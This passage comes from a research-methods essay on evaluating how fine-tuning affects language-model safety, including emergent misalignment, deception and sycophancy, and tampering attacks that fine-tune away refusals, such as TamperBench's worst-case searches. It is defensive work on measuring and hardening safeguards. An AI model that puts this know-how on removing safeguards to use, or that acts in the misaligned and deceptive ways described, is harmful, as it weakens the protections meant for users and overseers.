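The same correlation makes it easier to detect a change in behaviour between two training lengths. Under these assumptions, the difference between two checkpoints in one run has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for two separate runs with different seeds. Checkpoints from one run can therefore show change during training more precisely than separate runs can, but they provide less information about the level of the curve.

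*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse the right requests, compared two seeds for three training recipes at up to twelve epochs. This gave 35 comparisons for each measure but only three pairs of runs. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark. With so few runs, these gaps are only a rough guide to how much results can vary between seeds.

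The timing of an effect can also vary between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint before misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. By then the model had learned 97% of the coding task in the first run and 75% in the second. Saving more checkpoints from a single run would not have revealed this difference.

Decay branches from one main run are dependent as well. To measure variation between seeds, a team must repeat the main run and its branches, which takes 3,525 steps for three seeds. Separate runs are fully independent only if each has its own seed, since runs with the same seed may see the same examples in the same order.

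### New data or repeated data

At a batch size of 16, a run of 1,000 steps processes 16,000 examples. A dataset of 16,000 provides new examples at every step, but with a dataset of 4,000, the first pass ends at step 250 and the model then sees every example three more times. Curves from the two runs, both plotted against step count, therefore measure different treatments after step 250.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three reasoning tests after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass through 51,200. They trained each combination of dataset size and number of passes separately with its own complete schedule, so unfinished learning-rate decay can't explain the gap. Part of the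 gap came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which the single-pass models did only 24% of the time and the 32-pass models about 89%.

O'Neill and colleagues instead found that new data helped more than repetition. With the total number of examples processed held fixed, training on 10,000 fresh examples rather than repeating 5,000 lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This is compatible with the results of Kopiczko and colleagues, in which reasoning improved with repetition even while validation loss rose. A safety team can't assume that misalignment or refusal will follow either pattern.

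The number of epochs a model can train for before overfitting also varies widely. Validation loss in the O'Neill experiments was lowest at about two epochs, whereas *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found no overfitting until after 64 repetitions in its setup. Four epochs may therefore be far too much training in one experiment and mild in another.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in ten of twelve combinations of model, task and dataset size. Four epochs meant four times as many steps, so this result alone doesn't show whether repetition or longer training caused the loss. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and saw no extra forgetting from repetition. This suggests that longer training caused the loss, although the two studies used different models and tests.

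A team can separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of repeated examples with one extra run at the longest length. It trains two models for 1,000 steps each, one on 16,000 distinct examples and the other on four passes over 4,000 of them. If only the second model is misaligned, repetition was necessary for the effect at that length. The plot should mark where each pass over the data ends.

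### Matching the design to the claim

Any checkpoint can support an existence claim, because a person who stops the run there has that model. A durability claim must also be tested on mid-run checkpoints, because an attacker can stop wherever the safeguard is weakest. The attacker can instead let the learning rate fall to zero if that works better, so a team should test finished runs of several lengths as well as the checkpoints saved along the way.

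A claim about typical developers requires evidence from finished runs on the schedule their tools use. The difference between a finished run and a checkpoint also affects Schreiber and Goldstein's advice to stop early. With linear decay, a planned eight-step run applies only a little over half as much total learning rate as a 40-step run stopped at step 8. The model from the planned eight-step run may be safer but may not have learned the task.

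A team can use constant-rate checkpoints to trace the shape of a curve or the timing of an effect, as long as it says the result applies to constant-rate training. Branches are better if the curve is meant to describe finished models.

Comparisons between methods are less affected by this problem, but they can still mislead. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares two optimisers, notes that its mid-schedule checkpoints don't show what a shorter finished run would achieve, but that comparing the two at each checkpoint is still fair because they share a schedule. That is true of the models at that checkpoint, but their order could still change by the end of training because, as *Survey of Optimizers* observes, some methods do well while the learning rate is high and others gain more from the final decay. Showing that one defence protects finished models better than another therefore requires finished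 models of both.

The learning-rate schedule used to train a safeguard may also affect how the model responds to later fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with and without a final decay, each fine-tuned at its best learning rate. The 8-billion-parameter model without decay had a higher loss before fine-tuning but scored 1.1 points above the best model with decay afterwards. The study measured general performance, so the effect on safeguards is unknown. A durability test should start from the finished model that a developer would release, because a checkpoint from the middle of safeguard training may be easier or harder to change.

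## Positive controls for null results

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on some dataset and its refusal rate stays the same. The data may be harmless, the learning rate may have been too low for the model to learn anything, or the test may have missed a real change. A positive control is a check with a known expected result that helps rule out the last two explanations. Home virus tests have a control line for the same reason, and a negative result is invalid if the line doesn't appear.

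### Four checks

| Check | What a null result means if the check fails |
|---|---|
| Training loss fell | The model learned little or nothing, so there is no evidence about the data |
| The trained behaviour appears on new prompts of the same kind | The model didn't learn the behaviour, so there was nothing to spread to other situations |
| A dataset known to cause the effect does so at the same settings | The training was too weak, or this model resists the effect whatever the data |
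| The evaluation detects a model known to have the flaw | The effect may be present but invisible to this test |

A fall in loss is weak evidence that a model learned the behavior it was trained on, because it may only have copied the style of the answers. A stricter check is whether a model trained on bad financial advice also gives bad advice on financial questions it hasn't seen. Passing this check doesn't show that training lasted long enough to cause misalignment, since the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned.

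Their medical experiments illustrate the third check. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused significant misalignment in only 28% of model-seed combinations, whereas fine-tuning on reckless medical advice caused it in all twelve models. Fine-tuning could therefore misalign the models that insecure code had left unaffected, and the benchmark could detect it. But this was an easy control, because many of the benchmark's questions also concern safety and harm. A control with a very strong effect can succeed at settings too weak to reveal a subtler effect, so a control's expected effect should be close in size to the one under study.

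The third check for a durability claim is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model without the safeguard. If that model keeps refusing too, the training was too weak to test the safeguard.

### Checking re-implemented defences

Researchers who test other people's defences also need positive controls, because a badly implemented defence looks the same as one that doesn't work. *TamperBench* found that most defences failed against its full attacks. It includes new implementations of seven of the defences it tested, and it first tried to show that each of these could produce some benefit.

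One of the seven, *SDD* (2025), trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Later fine-tuning on harmful data should then also reduce the model's general capability. The TamperBench researchers found little defensive effect at the published learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so they used 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times higher. The defence then held against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and the model lost general capability after fine-tuning on 50 or 100, as intended, though the numbers did not exactly match the original paper's. Without this check, the benchmark would have counted SDD as a failure when the defensive training had probably been too weak to work.

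RSN-Tune is meant to protect refusals against benign fine-tuning by training only the neurons that respond to harmful requests and matter little for other tasks. The researchers' reimplementation showed no improvement, and neither did the original code when they ran it, so a copying error is an unlikely explanation. The method may not work, or it may work only with other models or settings. Another possibility is that the benign fine-tuning damaged the undefended model too little for a defence to make a visible difference.

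The other defences passed, some more convincingly than others. In this table, StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, with answers scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

| Defence | Test | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | StrongREJECT after LoRA fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| CTRL | StrongREJECT after LoRA fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| TAR | StrongREJECT, average over five attacks | 0.760 | 0.717 |
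| CRL | Success rate of an attack through prompts | 15% | 5% |

For the seventh, T-Vaccine, the researchers measured a harmfulness rate of 7%, compared with 14.97% in the original paper.

These tests show that the code does something useful, but not that the defences are strong. The Booster test used an attack that raised the undefended model's score to only 0.18. The CRL test involved no fine-tuning, so it is not evidence that CRL survives fine-tuning.

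### A null result that passes some of the checks

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To compare behaviours with different starting rates, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

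shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose misalignment rate went from 13.5% to 13.7%.

Domingues and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the Qwen result. The LoRA matrices had converged and were active during testing, and the number of usable test items was normal. Every dataset had at least 4,000 examples, a minimum they had set to reduce the chance that too little data would cause a weak result. The same datasets and settings had misaligned other models.

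That last point only partly satisfies the third check, because the same settings can affect one model less than another. Qwen3.8-27B uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 pass information between tokens through a different mechanism, which LoRA left unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited the effect of the training. They also used one seed, one epoch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, although their scaling factor of about 11 strengthened the updates.

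A run at a higher learning rate, or one that also trained the untouched mechanism, would help test whether Qwen3.8-27B is resistant to emergent misalignment. The sycophancy dataset allows a more direct check because it trains one of the behaviours in the benchmark. If the model did not become more sycophantic after training on sycophantic answers, the recipe failed to teach the behaviour, and the null result is weak evidence about emergent misalignment. An increase in sycophancy would make the case for real resistance much stronger. Until this question is settled, the results support only the conclusion that this recipe did not misalign the model.

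### Tests that miss a real effect

A model with a known flaw is a useful positive control only if the flaw is the kind under study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, StrongREJECT gave no strong signal on models that another test showed were clearly misaligned. Emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions, while StrongREJECT contains harmful requests. A team could therefore validate StrongREJECT on a model with its refusals removed and still miss emergent misalignment.

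The eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment can also miss changes in behavior. Domingues and colleagues averaged their results over eight models. After training on insecure code, the misalignment rate on those questions was 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. After training on one set of flawed mathematics answers, the rate was again 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that broad misalignment and untruthfulness often occurred separately. Only five of the 15 cases with at least one of them had both.

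The language of a test can also hide an effect. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on harmless Portuguese data for one epoch. The fine-tuned model complied with harmful Portuguese requests four times as often as the original model. Local-language tests usually showed larger changes than English ones, so a team that tested only in English could mistake a real loss of safety for a null result.

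### Controls against false effects

Benign-data controls guard against the opposite error of attributing a change to bad content when any similar training would have caused it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two such controls from the original study of emergent misalignment. Training on secure code caused no broad misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is more informative because its code is just as insecure and only the apparent intention differs.

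Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and found almost no shift. The thirteenth dataset, insecure code, shares less than 5% of its prompts with its control, so any difference between the two could come partly from the prompts.

A benign control can also keep a method from being wrongly blamed for a loss of capability. Llama 3 8B models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08 after training with CTRL, which rewrites training data to make a model safer. The TamperBench researchers then trained a model on the same kinds of data without the rewriting, and its score also collapsed, so the rewriting was not needed to explain the drop.

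Harmless data can be a poor control if they differ superficially from the bad data. The clearest case is *An Emergent Mirage*, in which researchers took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also ran the opposite order. During training, they tested checkpoints on the original study's eight questions. They counted a response as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

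At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover within five steps of safe training, or 40 examples, less than 1% of the safe data. It then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky answers again. This null result suggested that a brief repair could protect a model against later bad training.

Most of the rapid recovery came from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could also become misaligned again, so the length difference had produced both a false effect and a false null.

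How length had this effect is less clear. Longer answers may have taught the model a different style that carried over to the test questions, or the judge may have scored long answers differently. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no sign that its judge favoured longer answers, which received slightly higher harm scores (a correlation of 0.21 in one group of responses). The length of training answers doesn't always matter. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples grouped by answer length, and found no consistent relation between length and successful attacks. But a team can't know in advance whether length will matter for its own data, and matching it takes little effort.

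### Stating a null result as a bound

"We saw no misaligned answers" is more useful with an upper limit. If the true rate is *p* and responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If none of 300 responses is bad, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate of bad responses is 0.99%. A true rate of 1% would still produce no bad responses in about one such test out of twenty, so a fair summary is "below about 1%" rather than "zero".

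A small test gives a much weaker bound. *SDD* reports a harmfulness rate of 0% for its defended chat model, even after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The paper's other percentages, such as 26.7% (8 out of 30), are consistent with a test of about 30 questions. With that many questions, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 10%.

Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't replace testing new questions. Zero bad answers in 50 responses to each of eight questions gives an average rate below about 0.75% for those eight. But if some questions reliably trigger bad behaviour and others never do, up to 31% of all such questions could still be triggers, even if the eight were chosen at random.

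The limit rises further if the judge misses bad answers. If the fourth check shows that the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit from 300 responses rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

### Equivalence testing

The zero-event formula doesn't work when the starting model already misbehaves. Suppose 13.5% of 300 answers are misaligned both before and after fine-tuning. The observed change is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either way. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, yet the data are compatible with a rise of five points.

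Equivalence testing requires evidence that any change is small. Researchers choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of at least that size and one to rule out a fall of at least that size. In the usual version, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin in both directions. If only a loss of safety matters, one of the two tests is enough.

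A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 percentage points. Four of the twelve models it tested for equivalence showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the equivalence test.

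A margin of ten points would be far too wide for many safety claims. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used a margin of 3 points to test whether a method for generating text faster changes safety. In its core experiment, with 16,783 paired samples, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were capability tests with an observed difference of zero. The paper attributes their failure to the approximate confidence interval, which breaks down at the top of the scale. Safety tests often produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so they need exact methods.

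Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any null result can pass if they choose the margin afterward. They could base it on the smallest change that would alter a decision to release the model, or on a fraction of the positive control's effect. If a known harmful dataset raises misalignment by 30 points, a margin of 3 points means ruling out effects a tenth that size or larger.

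Tests with smaller margins need more responses. If the true rate is 5% both before and after training, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 900 independent responses from each model to have an 80% chance of passing, and a test with a 1-point margin needs about 8,100. Teams also need multiple fine-tuning runs to account for variation between seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, a team needs at least seven runs to establish a 3-point margin for the average run, even if the observed average change is zero and the evaluation adds no noise.

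More prompts can't make up for untested learning rates. A bound of 1% from 300 responses describes one model, trained at one setting, and a model trained at ten times the learning rate may behave differently. A bound across a range of settings depends on the number of training runs, not the number of responses. By the earlier calculation for random search, if the safeguard holds in 40 runs at random settings, it could still fail in up to 7% of the range. After one run, it could fail in up to 95%.

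## Separating a safety effect from general capability loss

A sweep that reaches high learning rates will produce some badly damaged models, and damage can move a safety score in either direction. A model that can no longer write sentences can neither refuse a harmful request nor give useful help with it, so one judge may count its output as harmful and another as harmless. Researchers therefore need to measure general capability at every setting, alongside the behaviour they are studying.

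### The two-axis plot

In a plot of the targeted safety effect (vertical axis) against capability loss (horizontal axis), each setting is one point, and a line joins the points in order of training strength. The table gives invented results for one model fine-tuned at five learning rates, without a defence and with each of two defences. Each cell shows the rise in harmful answers, then the fall in accuracy on a general test, both in percentage points.

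| Learning rate | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 45 / 2 | 20 / 1 | 10 / 2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 / 8 | 45 / 2 | 18 / 8 |
| 10⁻³ | 30 / 40 | 60 / 8 | 12 / 40 |

Without a defence, the curve climbs almost vertically at first. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, harmful answers have risen by 45 points and accuracy has fallen by only 2, so a general decline is unlikely to explain the rise. Between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the curve turns down and to the right, and harmful answers become rarer because the model is failing at everything.

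Defence A only weakens the training. At each of its four highest learning rates, harmful answers and capability loss match those of the undefended model at the next lower learning rate. At 10⁻⁴ it cuts the rise in harmful answers from 45 points to 20, but anyone can reverse that by tripling the learning rate. Defence B protects refusal itself, because harmful answers rise much less for the same capability loss (10 points instead of 45 when accuracy has fallen by 2).

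Weakening the training could still help developers who never change their recipe. But they also want the model to learn its task, and Defence A may delay that just as much. Performance on the fine-tuning task is therefore worth recording as a third quantity.

The benign-data control belongs on the same plot. Its curve shows how the safety score changes as capability falls when the training data contain nothing bad. If the bad-data curve coincides with it, the plot gives no evidence that the bad content had its own effect.

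### Small learning rates and general ability

The same kind of plot is useful for studying ordinary task learning. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned open models on two tasks that such models do badly at first. MedCalc requires clinical calculations based on patient notes, and ESCI requires rating how well a product matches a shopper's search. The paper plotted task performance against the average score on three general tests, which covered instruction following, school mathematics and coding.

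In most cases, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave about the same task performance as higher rates, with much less damage to general ability. Many earlier papers that reported severe damage used rates such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. But a low rate did not always remove the damage, and it sometimes left task performance noticeably lower.

Lin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage. For a fixed gain G on the new task and updates of size λ:

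loss of general ability ≤ k₁G + k₂G²λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller updates shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound allows for some damage however low the learning rate is. This is consistent with the cases where a low rate was not enough, though an upper bound doesn't predict how much damage will occur.

The largest update that keeps damage within a given tolerance also depends on how many tokens the model finds improbable. If an average training example contains *s* of them, that update is proportional to 1/√*s*, so examples with a quarter as many would allow updates twice as large. This could explain why models trained on ESCI labels alone did about as well at 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁶, while models that also learned to write out their reasoning needed the lower rate. The learning rate at which general damage begins may therefore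 differ between two datasets on the same topic if their answers have different formats.

The paper also compares methods for preserving general ability. These are averages over three models trained on MedCalc at 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Accuracy on MedCalc | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% |
| FLOW | 46.9% | 69.2% |
| Wise-FT | 19.8% | 72.7% |

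Wise-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. It is the best method if judged only by general ability, but here it learned little of the task. Its result resembles that of Defence A.

Lin and colleagues' TALR gives less weight to tokens the model finds hard. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it scored 2.5 points higher on general ability and 3.3 points lower on the task. From these figures alone, we can't tell whether TALR improves the trade-off or simply trains less. Comparing the two methods over several learning rates could distinguish these explanations. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that methods which reweight the training data tend to underperform on the new task, while standard fine-tuning learns the task but forgets more. It proposes lowering the learning rate on high-loss batches instead of changing the data.

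*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) shows how easily a developer could choose a damaging setting. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to select software tools, using two combinations of learning rate and batch size. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the model scored 66.3% on the task, and its average on six general tests fell from 65.0% to 63.5%. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, it scored 67.4% on the task, but its general average fell to 54.3%. A developer who chose by task score would have picked the second setting, which lowered the general average by more than nine additional points. Its advantage on the 97-question task test was equivalent to one more correct answer.

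### TamperBench's protocol

*TamperBench* uses capability loss to decide which settings count. The benchmark covers 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with defences. It includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal representations as it answers, without changing the weights.

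| Setting | Values in the search |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three formats |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8, 16, 32 or 64, with alpha fixed at twice the rank |
| Batch size | 16 |

Each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack gets 40 trials, or 6,720 trials in all. The ninth attack was too expensive to sweep, so the researchers ran it at one published setting. Every fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples, and 1,024 steps would pass over them about twelve times. (The published settings also specify one epoch, or about 85 steps, but the training library normally lets a step limit override the number of epochs.)

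The researchers run an automated search for the highest score on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness. After each trial, they measure both that score and general capability, using 560 MMLU-Pro questions for the latter. After the search, they discard every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its starting value, and report the most harmful model that remains.

The 10% capability limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%, but one that starts at 20% may fall only to 18%. With 560 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points for either model, so whether a trial near the limit counts depends partly on chance.

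The search also applies the capability limit only at the end, so it can use many of its 40 trials on models that the limit excludes. A search that accounted for the limit from the start might find a more harmful model, so the reported scores may understate what an attacker could achieve within the limit. However, picking the highest of many noisy results biases the scores upward.

### Results for defended models

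Within the limit, tampering raised the worst-case StrongREJECT score of every one of the 21 models above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

Among the released defences, CRL helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It made almost no difference when the data was harmful, with an average of 0.85 for both models and worst cases of 0.87 and 0.88. Even the scores for harmless data come from settings the search chose because they did the most harm, so they show how bad an accident could be but not how often ordinary developers would have one.

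TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model had already lost much of its general capability before any tampering. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Formatting explained part of the gap, because the defended model gave no letter answer in 22% of its responses. When a judge model graded the content of the answers, accuracy rose only to 24%.

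The capability limit does not count this damage, because it compares each tampered model with its own untampered version. A TAR model could fall to about 16% and still qualify, while an undefended model had to stay above 40%. A two-axis plot would show the problem if every curve measured capability loss from the original undefended model, because TAR's curve would start far to the right.

Some of TAR's protection seems to be a real safety effect rather than general capability loss. After harmful tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. It is unclear whether a model could still refuse that often after tampering without losing so much capability.

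After the validation described in the previous section, the researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models and ran the same search. T-Vaccine damaged the Llama models as badly as CTRL did, leaving MMLU-Pro accuracy at 7–9%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. Even so, the average StrongREJECT score after harmful tampering was at least 0.70 with either defence. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

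Several of these defences had been designed for weaker attackers, and their default settings may not have suited the models. The researchers therefore also tested two of them, Booster and a variant of TAR, against a weaker attacker that was limited to 64 steps and training data that was only 2% harmful. They found the strongest attack of this kind against each undefended model, then used an automated search to tune the defence against it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the tuned defence, because it might have worked only against the attack it was tuned on.

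In the weakened test, tuning Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Tuning the TAR variant cut the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss with Booster fell from 14 points of MMLU-Pro accuracy to 8. But full-strength attacks still reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.82 or more against both defences, with or without tuning. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B therefore supports a durability claim only against attackers limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data.

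### How the limit changes the result

To show how much a result depends on the capability limit, researchers can repeat the selection at several limits:

worst case at limit *c* = highest harm among settings whose capability loss is at most *c*

Raising the limit *c* can only add settings, so the worst case never falls as *c* rises. In the invented table, the worst case at a limit of 1 point is 20 without a defence, 20 with Defence A and 4 with Defence B. At a limit of 2 points, the corresponding values are 45, 45 and 10. Defence A matches the undefended model at every limit, which confirms that it only weakens the training.

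*TamperBench* reports harmfulness with capability loss limited to 10%, limited to 20%, and without a limit. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that damaged would probably be little help with harmful tasks, even if its answers scored highly on StrongREJECT.

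One reasonable objection to a strict limit on capability loss is that someone who wants help with one kind of task might accept a large loss of ability elsewhere. A 10% limit on the loss of general knowledge would exclude the model this person would use. Testing the specific skill would show whether such a model is useful, but these tests are harder to run and publish when the skill is dangerous. Reporting results at several limits is a practical compromise.

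A small change in the limit on general capability loss can also change which method looks better. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bar exam questions using ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers under the guidance of a copy that has seen a good answer. They then compared the largest task gain each method achieved within the limit. With a 2-point limit, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation 8.6, close to a tie given the variation between seeds. When the limit was 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning still gained 7.3 points, but self-distillation gained 18.5.

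Jumps like this can occur when a sweep contains only a few settings and one falls just outside the limit. Before drawing a conclusion, a team should add learning rates near the point where capability loss reaches the limit. It also has to choose its main limit in advance, as with an equivalence margin.

### Choosing settings by task performance

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) argues that safety researchers should choose the fine-tuning settings a developer would choose. There are too many settings to test them all, and developers normally keep whichever ones do best on held-out examples of their task. If safety researchers did the same, their results would describe models that people might use, and they could compare defences on a common basis. Papers on two well-known defences, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, differ in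 learning rate, number of epochs, LoRA rank, trained layers, test questions and judge, so readers can't compare their results directly.

They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, school science questions (ARC), harder science questions with written reasoning (Science10k) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The fifth is Alpaca. They tried four LoRA configurations for each model and dataset, trained for five epochs and tested a checkpoint after each epoch. The safety test contained 1,840 harmful requests, and they used Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, to judge the responses.

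Harmfulness often rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, the 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only Llama-1B was more harmful on average. Task accuracy was usually highest at the final epoch, so the checkpoint a developer would pick was often safer than earlier checkpoints.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the mechanism behind this recovery is unclear. Their learning rate fell linearly over the five epochs, so later checkpoints had both more training and a lower learning rate. Separate runs of one, two and five epochs, each with its own full decay, would show whether longer training or the falling rate restores safety.

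Choosing by task performance also makes a defence easier to interpret. After ordinary LoRA training, SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes to keep them close to the directions that separate a safety-trained model from its base. The table shows results for Llama-8B on GSM8K.

| Model | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
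| SafeLoRA, least harmful checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The least harmful SafeLoRA model had learned little of the task, so its low harm rate is weak evidence that the defence works. The most accurate SafeLoRA model is much better evidence, because it had learned almost as much as the LoRA model and gave less than half as many harmful answers. On Science10k, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was less accurate than LoRA's (69.9% compared with 74.1%) and more harmful (6.7% compared with 3.6%).

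However, several settings often perform about equally well on the task. In the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, some learning rates gave task scores within 3 points of the best but lowered general capability by more than 12 points. A safety study should therefore cover the whole realistic range described earlier, not just the best setting. Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴, a value recommended in a fine-tuning library's documentation. They used task performance to choose only the LoRA configuration and the epoch, so their results don't show what a developer who also tuned the learning rate would get.

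Choosing settings by task performance also ignores deliberate misuse. An attacker can keep the checkpoint from the first or second epoch if it is the most harmful, regardless of its score on school science. The worst-case search in *TamperBench* would include that checkpoint if it kept enough general capability.

### Judges and incoherent answers

Some of the highest harm rates that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured were probably false. Training on ARC or BoolQ teaches a model to answer with a single letter or word, and some models then answered the safety questions in the same way. When asked how to destroy evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard classified the answer as unsafe. Llama Guard also classified as unsafe many of the single-letter answers from a version of Qwen-4B trained on ARC.

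The LoRA checkpoint of Qwen-4B that was most accurate on ARC had a harm rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. For Qwen-8B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. With SafeLoRA, the most accurate Qwen-4B checkpoint had a harm rate of 5.8%. SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence in the answers, so part of the apparent safety gain may come from giving the judge readable text.

StrongREJECT can mislead in the opposite direction. It scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused, so a model that writes poor answers can look safe. After harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less detailed and convincing. Reporting the refusal rate separately prevents readers from mistaking weaker answers for stronger safety.

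Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers, of which 15 are coherent and harmful, 45 are coherent and safe, and 40 are incoherent. The measured harm rate is 35% if the judge marks half of the incoherent answers as unsafe, 15% if it marks them all as safe, and 25% if they are excluded. Researchers should report the number of answers in each of the three categories, since any single rate depends on how they treated the incoherent answers.

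Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They measured it with GPT-2 and found that the harm rates Llama Guard assigned to Qwen-4B tended to rise with perplexity. Checking perplexity takes little compute and helps find suspicious checkpoints, but it can miss some failures. For example, a model that repeats one word may have low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict. Reading a small random sample of answers from each checkpoint would catch both high-perplexity and repetitive answers.

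### Capability measures for refusal, honesty and misalignment

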